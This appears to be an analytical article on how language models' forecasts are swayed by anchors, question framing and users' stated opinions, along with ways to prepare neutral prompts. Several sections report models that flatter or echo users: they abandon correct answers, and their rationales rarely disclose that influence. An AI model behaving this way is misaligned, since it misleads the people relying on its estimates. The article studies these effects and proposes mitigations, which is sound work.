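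| *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* | gpt-oss-120B | Invented quantities | 0.90 to 1.01 |
| Yang | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Number of errors, with a count stated as fact | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| Yang | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same | 0.05 and 0.04 |

In the table, GPT-4o has an index of 0.13 for prices and 0.94 for counted errors, and gpt-oss-120B's values span almost the whole scale. A claim that a model "anchors" or "resists anchoring" therefore means little unless it specifies the task and the kind of number.

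### Why the results differ

Some studies find that stronger models anchor less, while others find strong anchoring in GPT models that were among the best of their time. One likely reason for the lower anchoring is that stronger models know more answers. When gpt-oss-120B knew a fact, its median anchoring index was exactly zero, and when it could not know, it gave an answer close to the anchor. Neither giving the model a more or less agreeable persona nor telling it that the question was an anchoring experiment changed this much. People, by contrast, anchor substantially even on subjects they partly know.

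A knowledgeable model may therefore resist anchoring on trivia questions, but that resistance need not extend to forecasts. No model can look up whether the data centre will open by 31 December, though news reports provide some evidence, which an invented quantity would lack. The forecast lies somewhere between the experiment's two conditions, and the experiment does not show which one it is closer to.

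A model's susceptibility to anchors also depends on its confidence, which may not match its accuracy. Owusu and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by Owusu and Feldman, in which models could resist anchors when they were confident and wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. Susceptibility also depended on post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A forecast that does not move when the prompt contains a stray number could therefore come from a model that is confident in a bad estimate.

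Another difference is whether the model has any reason to use the number. A number from a slot machine is unrelated to the answer, but a user who writes that a passage has exactly six errors appears to know something, and has also told the model to find six. Yang acknowledges that the experiment does not separate anchoring from following instructions or copying a number. Whatever the cause, the work was poor. For a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt said there were six, it repeated that correction and added five unsupported ones, four of them about spaces that did not exist.

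The same study shows why an analyst needs a neutral condition. When the prompt gave no number, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average. When the prompt overstated the count by two, the model reported that count every time, so the "high" number lowered its answers and brought them closer to the truth. The two Gemini models barely responded to the stated count, but they also reported too few errors under every prompt. Their low index may reflect a tendency to report few errors more than resistance to bad information.

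Earlier assessments can have a similar influence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models that rate other texts, and adding information about a previous score lowered the ratings from seven of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 0.71 points. The added text contained more than the score, so the number alone may not explain the drops. Ratings are also not probabilities, but an analyst who pastes last month's forecast into a new prompt creates a very similar situation.

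The most direct way to separate the pull of a number from the credibility of its source is to use the same number twice with different descriptions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) does this with 50 factual questions about quantities. The anchors are 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition they come from an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other from a "reliable reference source". Because the anchors are ratios, the index uses logarithms:

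index = [ln(estimate with high anchor) − ln(estimate with low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

Suppose the model must estimate the data centre's planned capacity, and the true figure is 180 megawatts. The anchors are then 270 and 120. If the model answers 200 and 170 after the random numbers, the index is ln(200/170)/ln(270/120), or 0.20. If it answers 240 and 140 when the same numbers come from the reliable source, the index is 0.66. The difference of 0.46 measures how far the model distinguishes between the sources, and would be zero if the index were 0.66 in both conditions. According to the paper, this difference does not measure accuracy, since both anchors are wrong and a model that knows the true figure can reasonably ignore them.

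### Does more reasoning reduce anchoring?

Some evidence suggests that reasoning reduces anchoring. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which the model playing the seller was told to use anchoring against the buyer. Reasoning models were less prone to the effect. In a separate study, Huang and colleagues found that making a model reason explicitly reduced anchoring in most of their tests, though no remedy they tried reduced it by more than about 10%. Both studies measured quantities rather than probabilities.

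Comparing reasoning models with other models cannot by itself show that reasoning causes a difference in anchoring, because the models usually also differ in age, size and training. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning and found that no level changed anchoring. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering helped slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. The study used only five anchoring questions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from reasoning.

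Strong models can still anchor even with plenty of reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning set to high, to estimate quantities that would decide a bet involving a donation. Each question named either a low threshold (the 20th percentile) or a high one (the 80th). When a value below the threshold was the good outcome, the model's estimates were usually much higher with the high threshold. The good outcome was below the threshold in both versions, so a preference for that outcome does not explain the difference.

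This result is closer to forecasting practice than the slot machine is, because forecasting questions often name a threshold. A question about whether at least 100 megawatts will be running by 31 December suggests that 100 is a plausible figure. Its writer may well have chosen that number for a reason, so moving the estimate somewhat toward it could be warranted. O'Hagan's exercise with the 2 million and 8 million thresholds found a similar pattern in people. None of these experiments measured how far a threshold moves the probability of an event. Measuring this would take paired prompts of the kind already described.

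### Questions that favour an answer

A question can favour an answer without containing a number or an opinion. "Given the delay to the cooling system, will the centre open on time?" draws attention to one piece of bad news. If the delay is already in the news reports, the question adds no information, so the estimate should match the one from the neutral prompt.

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around such questions, drawn from law, medicine, finance and instructions for robots, to measure which answers models choose. In one case, a person wants to know how to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the model must classify the legal issue as "courts". Some versions use the wording "Is this a courts question?", others suggest that it is a consumer question, and others add a detail from the story that points toward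 one of the two. Each version also has a negated form, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" Negating the courts question changes the correct response from yes to no, which catches models that simply agree.

The nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, often had high average accuracy but almost never answered every version of a question correctly. Even an accurate model would rarely do so in law, finance and medicine, where each case has at least 54 yes-or-no versions. A model that answered 95% of them correctly, with errors falling at random, would get all 54 right only about 6% of the time. A better test of framing is whether accuracy rises when the question names the correct answer and falls when it names a wrong one. The benchmark's neutral multiple-choice questions make this comparison possible.

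Models may also favour one answer regardless of the question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on sentences containing words such as "probably" and "might". Models were told, for example, that Savir is probably going to be at the party, then asked whether it is true that he might be there or, in another form, whether that conclusion is false. Most models had a general bias, some towards "yes" and others towards "no". To expose this, Hasan and colleagues scored each model separately on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and questions whose correct answer was "no", then kept the lower score. Only nine models did better than chance. Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, depending on the use of negation.

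These are also choices, and numerical estimates may be more stable. Hasan and colleagues cite work by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, who asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities in one fixed format and found its answers coherent. But the preference directly affects forecasts read from the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A model inclined to say "yes" will give too high a probability to whichever outcome the question asks about, whether that is an on-time opening or a delay.

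### Gains and losses

Suppose the questioner takes the 40% estimate to a new chat and asks whether to sign a contract that depends on the centre opening on time. They could give the forecast as a 40% chance that it opens on time or a 60% chance that it doesn't. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested this kind of rewording in 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each prompt gave either the chance of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% or 80%) or the matching chance that it would not happen, and seven models recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

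The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt described the gain to "no" when it described the loss. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, changed its recommendation most often, in 63% of cases. GPT-5 still did so in 33%, more than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini at 29%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 23%. Random variation does not explain the effect, since repeated answers to the same description disagreed much less often in a follow-up test with three of the models.

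Describing the loss also made the action seem riskier, by an average of 0.29 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The increase was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 when it was 80%. Ratings by people who read a sample of the responses without knowing which description the model had seen showed a similar increase in risk.

These results concern choices and ratings. The prompt supplied the probability, so the study cannot show whether a model would estimate a different probability when asked about the loss. But the same sound forecast can lead to different advice depending on which of its two probabilities someone passes on. Stating both the 40% and the 60% would at least avoid emphasising one of them.

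### Complementary questions

An analyst can test a model's probabilities by asking about an event and its opposite in separate chats. The two answers should sum to 100%. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) illustrates this check with two questions, one asking whether women will make up more than half of the US Senate in 2035 and the other whether they will make up half or less. It also proposes checks on paraphrases and on quantities that can only move one way over time. By similar reasoning, the probability that the data centre will have opened by March cannot be lower than the probability that it will have opened by December. None of these checks requires knowing the outcome, so the analyst can run them as soon as the model has answered.

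In the earlier example, the model's answers of 40% for opening on time and 50% for missing the date summed to only 90%. Suppose the analyst now asks 100 times how likely the centre is to open late, and the answers average 70%. The "on time" and "late" answers then sum to 110%. The "late" answer implies a 30% chance of opening on time instead of 40%, a log-odds shift of −0.44. That is as large as the shift when the questioner said 10%, although nobody has expressed an opinion here. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the sum of two 100-run averages has a standard error of only 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 10-point excess.

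However, the wording may be at fault. "Late" could mean that the centre opens after 31 December, which leaves out the possibility that the company abandons it. If abandonment has a 5% probability, "on time" and "late" should sum to 95%, and the excess is 15 points. "Will not be running by 31 December" covers both cases and is the exact opposite of the original question.

A gap of 10 points is more serious for some pairs than for others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) therefore divides it by a measure of how uncertain the two forecasts are:

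violation = |p + q − 1| / √[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + β],

where p is the probability of the event, q is the probability of its opposite, and β is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For 40% and 70%, ignoring β, this is 0.10/√(0.24 + 0.21), or 0.15. For 5% and 85%, which fall short of 100% by the same 10 points, it is 0.24. The analyst then compares the result with a threshold that allows for random variation in the forecasts.

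*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities models gave for a statement and its negation added up to 100%, using 480 such pairs. When the probabilities came from the first token of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, the sums were off by an average of 29 points, and two-thirds of them were off by more than 10. Jev, a model designed to return decisions in a fixed format, was off by an average of 6 points. The statements were not forecasts, but the test measured probabilities, so it is more relevant to forecasting than the studies of choices are.

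The direction of the error depended on how the researchers obtained the probability. With first-token probabilities from Qwen, the probabilities of a statement and its negation summed to about 74% on average. When the model wrote its probabilities out, they summed to about 105%. The written answers looked more consistent than they were. Only 12% of the pairs missed 100% by more than 10 points, partly because the model answered either 95% or 5% in 70% of cases, and those two figures sum to 100%. Yet in 57 pairs it put the statement and its negation on the same side of 50%.

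A model's estimates of success and failure can sum to 100% and still lean systematically toward good or bad outcomes. *OptimismBench* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts a start-up's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. The second answer implies an 85% chance of success, so the failure question produces the more optimistic forecast. But answers of 85% and 15% would sum to 100% even if only 60% of such start-ups succeeded. Similarly, averaging the data-centre estimates of 40% and 30% to get 35% removes the contradiction, but the true chance could still lie well outside the 30–40% range.

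## How far stated views move estimates, and how far they should

Unlike a number on a slot machine, a questioner's opinion may be evidence. It can therefore be right to move an estimate some way toward that opinion, but it is hard to say how far.

### What an opinion is worth

Suppose the questioner in the data-centre example has commented on many earlier projects. They said "on time" before 70% of the projects that opened on time and before 40% of those that opened late. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the remark, 1.75. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

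odds after the remark = odds before the remark × likelihood ratio.

The neutral estimate of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.75 gives odds of 1.17, which is a probability of 54%. The warranted log-odds shift is ln(1.75), or 0.56.

When the questioner said 80%, the model's average estimate rose from 40% to 55%, a shift of 0.61 in log-odds. Given the questioner's track record, nearly all of that shift was warranted, and only about 0.05 was echoing. The model did worse with the pessimistic remark, which it gave too little weight. If the questioner always said either "on time" or "late", they said "late" before 30% of the punctual projects and 60% of the late ones. That likelihood ratio of 0.5 should lower the estimate from 40% to 25%, but the model lowered it only to 30%.

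This calculation assumes that the remark adds something to what the model already knows. But the questioner pasted two news reports into the chat and may have formed their opinion by reading them. If so, the model has already used that evidence, and moving further because of the opinion would count it twice. The ratio should therefore be based on projects with similar news. If the questioner said "on time" for 55% of those that finished on time and 50% of those that finished late, the ratio is 1.1 and the estimate should rise only to 42%. Most of the move to 55% would then be echoing.

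The other extreme is a well-calibrated questioner who has seen all of the model's evidence and more. Their 80% already takes that evidence into account, so the model should adopt it. Few users meet that standard, and few have any recorded track record, so the ratio is usually a judgement. An analyst who writes down a rough ratio before testing the model at least cannot adjust it afterwards to make the model look good.

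### Do models weigh evidence or seek approval?

The usual explanation of echoing is that training rewards it. Developers train many models on human ratings of their answers. Shapira and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people, and the automated raters trained to imitate them, rated answers higher when they agreed with the user. A model trained on such ratings learns to agree even when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that this explanation puts too much emphasis on the user, and that models treat any claim in the prompt as evidence and echo a user's claim when they give it too much weight.

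If sycophancy explains why stated views move a model's estimates, the user's view should move them more than other people's views do, and less when the user cannot see the answer. The user's mere preference for a particular answer should also move them. If the model instead treats stated views as evidence, a credible stranger's view should move the estimates more than the user's, and neither the user's preference nor whether the user can see the answer should matter.

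Shapira and colleagues tested four frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave each model multiple-choice questions it had already answered correctly, adding a sentence in favour of the wrong answer that another model had selected as the most plausible. They kept the substance of the sentence the same but varied its source. In one version the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by the option. In others the claim came from a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool that the model itself had called.

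Claims from the credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. When a professor and the user supported different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer switched to the professor's more often than to the user's. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). These results fit the evidence account, but they also mean that a user can gain influence by describing a claim as better supported, whether or not it is. Most models adopted a wrong answer nearly as often when the user merely reported that a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool returned it directly.

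The test of stated accuracy shows that models respond in the right direction, but it doesn't show whether they respond by the right amount. In a yes-or-no forecast, a source that is equally accurate for both outcomes has a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p), where p is its accuracy. Starting from 40%, a "yes" from a source with 90% accuracy should raise the estimate to 86%. A source with 50% accuracy should leave it at 40%, and one with 20% accuracy should lower it to 14%, because its "yes" is evidence for "no". The experiment could not check for this reversal because its questions had up to ten options, so a source that is right 20% of the time does better than guessing.

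Shapira and colleagues tested whether an audience affects echoing. They told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could reply, and in the other that only a private grader would see it. Both prompts said that the score depended only on correctness. The user's wrong belief made the models choose that answer more often, by a similar amount in both conditions. To check whether the models could use the information about who would see the answer, the researchers also gave them a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the response. The models could use it. Telling a model that the questioner will never see its forecast is therefore unlikely to remove much echoing.

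This result does not rule out approval as the original cause. Training could leave a model with a habit of agreeing that persists when the user is absent. The approval account would then explain how the habit arose, and the evidence account would describe how the model uses a claim.

Two further results fit the approval account better. First, when neither the user nor the friend offered any support, the models followed the user more often than the friend. The six older models in BASIL did the same when they estimated probabilities. Second, when the user backed a wrong answer or doubted the right one, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, changed 57% and 51% of their correct answers. When the user only wanted a particular answer, Llama changed 58% and Qwen 74%. A wish is not evidence that an answer is correct, so weighing evidence cannot easily explain these changes, although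 the models may have taken the wish as an instruction.

The comparison of Claude models described earlier again suggests a general tendency to revise, because Sonnet 5 followed both users and credible sources far more often than Opus 5 did. Shapira and colleagues found further support in the two small models, where removing weights linked to sycophancy also weakened responses to reliable sources.

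### From changed answers to changed probabilities

All the frontier results are counts of changed answers, so applying them to probabilities is an inference. A model whose confidence in an answer falls from 90% to 60% still gives the same answer. One that starts at 51% may change its answer after a small drop. Opus 5 could therefore have a low rate of changed answers and still shift its forecasts noticeably.

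For the two small models, Shapira and colleagues also measured the log-odds shift toward the claimed answer, using the probabilities of the option letters.

| Model and claim | Shift after user's claim | Shift after reliable source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, wrong claim | 5.59 | 6.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct claim | 5.91 | 6.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, wrong claim | 16.37 | 24.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, correct claim | 19.06 | 24.86 |

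The smallest of these shifts, 5.59, multiplies the odds by about 270 and would turn the data-centre forecast of 40% into more than 99%. Forecasts are unlikely to move that far. In BASIL, where models stated probabilities for uncertain outcomes, the largest average shift was 1.16. Token probabilities for multiple-choice answers are often close to 0 or 1, which makes shifts in log odds very large.

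The ratio between the columns is more useful than the figures themselves. For wrong claims, a bare "I believe" moved Llama 86% as far as a reliable source did, and Qwen 66% as far. A textbook or an expert should normally have a much higher likelihood ratio than an unexplained belief, so both models seem to have made too little distinction between the two kinds of evidence.

### Stated confidence

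People often say how sure they are, and a model should take this into account. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) tested this in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* by asking four models to predict how 800 unfinished conversations would end, for example whether a negotiation would lead to a deal. The models are now old, but the task is closer to forecasting than a test of facts is.

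When every suggestion from the user was wrong, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points for Qwen2 72B and by 38 to 45 points for the other three models. When every suggestion was right, accuracy rose by 18 to 42 points. If half the suggestions had been right, the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled for two of the models, while the other two would have lost about 5 and 7 points.

Wrong suggestions did less damage on questions about facts and logic than on forecasts. Llama 3.1 8B lost 16 points instead of 45, and Mixtral 8x22B lost 7 instead of 38. Sicilia and colleagues suspect that the built-in uncertainty of conversations explains the difference. This does not necessarily mean that models defer more when they forecast, because models with less certain starting estimates will change more answers even if they give every opinion the same weight. For example, a remark with a likelihood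 ratio of 4 changes the predicted outcome when it raises a 40% estimate to 73%, but not when it raises a 5% estimate to 17%.

The researchers then added a sentence in which the user claimed to be about 80% or about 20% sure of being right. On a yes-or-no question, these figures imply likelihood ratios of 4 and 0.25 if the user is well calibrated. If the model had considered the user's answer 40% likely, it should raise its estimate to 73% when the user is 80% sure and lower it to 14% when the user is 20% sure. If "20% sure" only means "I'm guessing", the estimate should hardly move.

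Hedging made very little difference. With wrong suggestions, Qwen2 72B lost 20 points when the user was 80% sure and 17 when the user was 20% sure. Mixtral lost 36 and 35, Llama lost 49 and 48, and Mistral 7B lost 42 in both cases. Sicilia and colleagues call the two larger models' response promising, but it was far smaller than the stated confidence would justify. These results give little reason to expect that adding "but I'm not sure" to an opinion will cancel its influence.

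The influence is also hard to detect from a model's reasoning. Sicilia and colleagues showed people explanations written by Qwen2, half of them produced after a wrong suggestion that the readers could not see. Readers found those explanations about as convincing as the rest, with no statistically significant difference. Only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned relying on a user's suggestion. Someone who receives a forecast with a persuasive rationale should therefore also ask to see the prompt.

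The same paper proposes a statistical correction that uses the model's confidence and the type of remark the user made to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right. With users whose stated confidence matched their accuracy, it explained 5.0% of the variation in whether answers were correct, while the standard method explained none. With users who were right half the time regardless of their stated confidence, neither method explained more than 0.2%. The correction can use a remark like "I'm 80% sure" only if such remarks are consistently related to how often users are right.

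### Claimed expertise

A professor's opinion about their own subject should usually carry more weight than a beginner's. Suppose a professor picks the right one of four options 90% of the time and a beginner 40% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other options. The professor's choice then favours that option over any other by a likelihood ratio of 27, and the beginner's by a ratio of 2.

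Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found almost no such difference in seven small open models. The user always supported a wrong answer, chosen at random. When the user claimed no expertise, the models agreed in 63.7% of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. When users described themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, the claimed level changed a model's agreement rate by at most 4.4%.

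One defensible reason for a model to ignore the claim is that anyone can type "I am a professor". The same caution should apply to users' answers, but these models adopted wrong answers most of the time.

Two of the seven models, OPT and Pythia, are plain text predictors that were never trained on human ratings, yet every model agreed with the user in at least 46.6% of cases. This behaviour therefore does not require training for approval. Weak models that did not know the answer may have repeated the letter they had just read, so the result is weaker evidence about stronger models that do know it.

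Grammatical person had a larger effect than expertise. Agreement was 13.6% higher on average when the prompt stated an opinion as "I" than when it used "they" for someone with the same credentials. Shapira and colleagues also found that an unsupported claim has more influence when it comes from the user than from a friend. Professors and textbooks did have more influence on the frontier models they tested, but those were third parties. They did not test whether the same models would respond differently to a user who claims to be an expert and one who claims to be a beginner.

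### Crowd forecasts

The median forecast of a large group is also an anchor, but a well-informed one, so a model may be right to move toward it even if the prompt gives no reasons for the forecast. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested how well two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, used such a median.

The models forecast 31 events from a public tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting site, giving a range of probabilities for each. The researchers used the midpoint as the estimate. They then told the models the tournament's median forecast and asked them to revise if appropriate. The prompt was far from neutral, because in it the researchers cited research showing that individual forecasters rarely do better than crowds. They also told the models that crowds are sometimes wrong and asked them to balance the two risks.

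Both models' forecasts improved after revision, with GPT-4's Brier score falling from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. However, averaging each model's first estimate with the crowd median did slightly better, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. Both differences from the revised forecasts were statistically significant, but the test treated three runs of each question as separate observations. Those runs share an outcome, so the advantage of averaging is less certain than the test result implies.

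The models also made larger revisions when they started further from the crowd, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between starting distance and revision size. Schoenegger and colleagues take this as a sign that the models moved roughly in proportion to the disagreement. But the correlation cannot show whether the models gave the crowd the right weight, because it would be perfect both for a model that always moved a tenth of the way to the crowd and for one that copied the crowd exactly.

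The experiment also cannot separate good use of the crowd's information from obedience to the prompt, which praised crowds. Testing a false median with the same praise would have helped, because a model that moved as far towards the false median as towards the true one would be responding to the description of the number. Testing the true median without the praise would have shown how much the wording contributed.

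Averaging avoids both problems. The analyst gets the model's estimate before giving it the crowd's estimate, then combines the two using a weight fixed in advance. For example, if the model puts the chance of an on-time opening at 40% and the crowd puts it at 60%, equal weights give 50%. This result doesn't depend on how the analyst would have described the crowd in the prompt.

### Market prices

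A prediction market offers contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so a contract's price can serve as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 when the data centre opens on time costs 60 cents, the implied probability is about 60%. Traders have probably read the two news reports and much else, and they lose money if they are wrong, so the price deserves much more weight than a casual remark of "I'd say 60%".

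*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) measured how seeing the market price affects a model's forecasts. Its system runs several copies of a model, each of which searches the news and makes a forecast, and then reconciles the results. On the 76 market questions in ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, the Brier scores were as follows.

| Information used | Brier score |
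|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with price, without search | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, without price | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

Without search, seeing the price improved the model's forecasts, but they were still worse than the price. The model had moved away from a good number without enough information to justify it. With search, the combination scored better than the price or the model alone, which suggests that the news helped. The set is small, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

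The table also shows that access to a market price can make a forecasting system look better than it is. A score of 0.103 is better than 0.116 but worse than the 0.096 that anyone could have scored by copying the price. Alur and colleagues point out that the best earlier system on this benchmark scored 0.109 on the market questions despite having the price in its prompt. They warn that such results may not carry over to questions that have no market. A user who receives a forecast should therefore ask whether the model saw a price and, if it did, how the price alone would have scored.

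On a harder set of 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, the price scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, but a combination of the two outperformed the price alone. A less accurate forecast can improve a better one if their errors differ enough. With these two scores, giving the system a small weight helps whenever the correlation between its errors and the market's is below about 0.94. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the correlation is calculated without subtracting the average error.

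More recent results are less clear about what models add to the market price. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reports that putting the price in the prompt substantially improved a search-based system's forecasts. With the price, the system's Brier score on 200 market questions was 0.026, compared with 0.034 for the price alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the three competing systems, which also saw the price, significantly outperformed the price alone. When a liquid market exists, its price is a sensible starting point, and a model needs new information to justify moving far from it.

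### Asking a model for the likelihood ratio

Since an analyst rarely knows the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, it is tempting to ask the model for it and apply Bayes' rule to the answer. Murphy tried this with search results. In separate requests, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical it would be if the event were not. The log of the likelihood ratio was then

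λ = ln[(r₁ + 0.5)/(r₀ + 0.5)],

where r₁ and r₀ are the two ratings and the added 0.5 prevents division by zero. Ratings of 8 and 4 give λ = 0.64, which would raise a 40% estimate to 56%.

Over 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of 0.117, better than the starting probabilities (0.136) but clearly worse than Murphy's system (0.088), which read the same evidence and revised its probability directly. Asking for the log ratio in a single request did even worse, because the answers were too large and often pointed in the wrong direction. The test used search results rather than opinions, but it gives little reason to trust a model's own figure for how far a questioner's view should move its estimate.

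Search results often repeat one another, so Murphy multiplied each λ by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding it to the log odds. The best version used 0.35, but this value was chosen on the same 80 questions, so its score is somewhat inflated. With that factor, the ratings of 8 and 4 would raise an estimate of 40% only to 45%. An opinion that partly repeats the news reports needs a similar discount, depending on how much of it came from those reports. The analyst can often ask the questioner.

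## Preparing the question before the model sees it

A model cannot anchor on a number or echo an opinion that is absent from its prompt, so an analyst who controls the prompt can prevent both by removing the number or opinion. The analyst can instead leave it in and add something to reduce its influence, such as an instruction to ignore it. In experiments that compare the two approaches directly, removal works better.

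### Separating the request

Suppose the questioner in the data-centre example writes a longer message: "They'll obviously make the deadline. I was on site last week and the backup generators were already running. I'd say 80%. Aren't these two reports too gloomy?" The analyst sorts it into the quantity to estimate, the evidence, and the opinions or suggested numbers.

| Part of the message | Type | Treatment |
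|---|---|---|
| "make the deadline" | Quantity | Define exactly |
| The two news reports | Evidence | Keep |
| The generators were running last week | Evidence | Keep, with date and source |
| "They'll obviously make" it | Opinion | Withhold |
| "I'd say 80%" | Opinion and number | Withhold |
| "too gloomy" | Opinion | Withhold |

The analyst then sends this request to a fresh chat: "A company has promised to open a new data centre by 31 December. Two news reports follow. In addition, a visitor to the site in September saw the backup generators running. Estimate the probability that the centre will be serving customers by 31 December and the probability that it will not." Asking for both probabilities keeps the wording from favouring either outcome. Suppose the model's estimates average 45%, up from 40% before the analyst added the generator sighting.

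The analyst also needs to separate evidence from opinion in the news reports. A contractor's statement that 90% of the servers are in place is evidence, though the 90 may also act as an anchor. A columnist's remark that the centre has "no chance" this year is opinion. When the analyst can't decide how to class a sentence, running the prompt with and without it will at least show how much it changes the model's estimate.

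Withholding an opinion can also lose information. If the questioner's track record justifies raising 40% to 54%, as in the earlier example, leaving the remark out of the prompt makes the estimate too low. The best solution is to ask what the opinion is based on and add those facts to the evidence. If the questioner has a good record but can't explain their view, the analyst can wait for the model's answer and then multiply its odds by the opinion's likelihood ratio, taken from projects with similar evidence.

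The questioner's opinion may have influenced which facts they mentioned, even if the opinion itself has been removed from the question. An optimist may mention the generators and leave out the unfinished cooling system. It therefore helps to ask the questioner for the strongest facts on each side.

### Why the chat should be fresh

Telling a model to disregard something it has read can be worse than giving it no instruction. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1. They added the person's race and gender to each scenario and measured how far the log odds of "yes" moved from their value without those details. The table gives the average size of the shift, regardless of direction.

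| Treatment | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would answer if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Given a redacted version later in the same chat | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every treatment moved the answers further from the ones the models gave without the details. Most treatments reduced the average differences between groups, so they would have seemed like improvements if only averages had been measured. The last row is the most relevant to forecasting. In that treatment, the chat contained a clean version of the scenario and an instruction to consider only that text, but it also still contained the original.

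A second experiment is closer to echoing. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing over washing up, and gave the model both sides' accounts. Only the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Relabelling a position as the user's own raised its log odds by an average of 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. Like the earlier shifts in multiple-choice token probabilities, these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect on a forecast. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic reversed the bias, to 5.9 against the user, while Qwen's shift stayed above 11 whatever the instruction. Neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" remove the influence because the prompt no longer shows which side is the user's.

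The models were poor at removing the information themselves. Christian and Mazor let the models send prompts to fresh copies of themselves, but they did so in only a minority of cases. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts it sent. Some prompts even omitted the question, as though the copy could see the earlier conversation. If a model prepares the neutral prompt, a person should read it before it is sent.

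### Turning statements into questions

A simple rewriting rule is to turn the user's statement into a question. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested this rule on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rewrote each of 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, as ten different statements. Two models then rated the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

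Answers to statements scored much higher than answers to questions, which scored close to zero. Whether the user wrote "I believe" or "I am convinced" made little difference, which fits Sicilia and colleagues' earlier finding that hedging an opinion barely reduces its influence.

The researchers then compared ways of treating the statements. Converted from their statistical model into odds, the results are as follows.

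| Treatment | Odds of a higher sycophancy rating, divided by |
|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the statement as a question and passes on only the question | 5.4 |
| The answering model rewrites the statement itself, then answers | 2.6 |
| The prompt tells the model to answer "without being sycophantic" | 1.9 |

The first two treatments use the same kind of rewriting, but only the first hides the original statement from the model that answers. Replacing "I believe" with "the user believes" helped much less, dividing the odds by about 1.3.

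These ratings measure tone and agreement rather than probabilities. A question also gives the model less to agree with or praise than a statement does, so some of the drop is almost guaranteed. Comparing the three treatments is more informative than the drop itself, because all three started from the same statements.

A mechanical rewrite can also preserve an anchor. It could turn "I think there's an 80% chance they'll make it" into "Is there an 80% chance they'll make it?", which removes the opinion but keeps the number. For a forecast, the rewritten question should leave out both the opinion and the number.

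### Estimating first and hearing the questioner second

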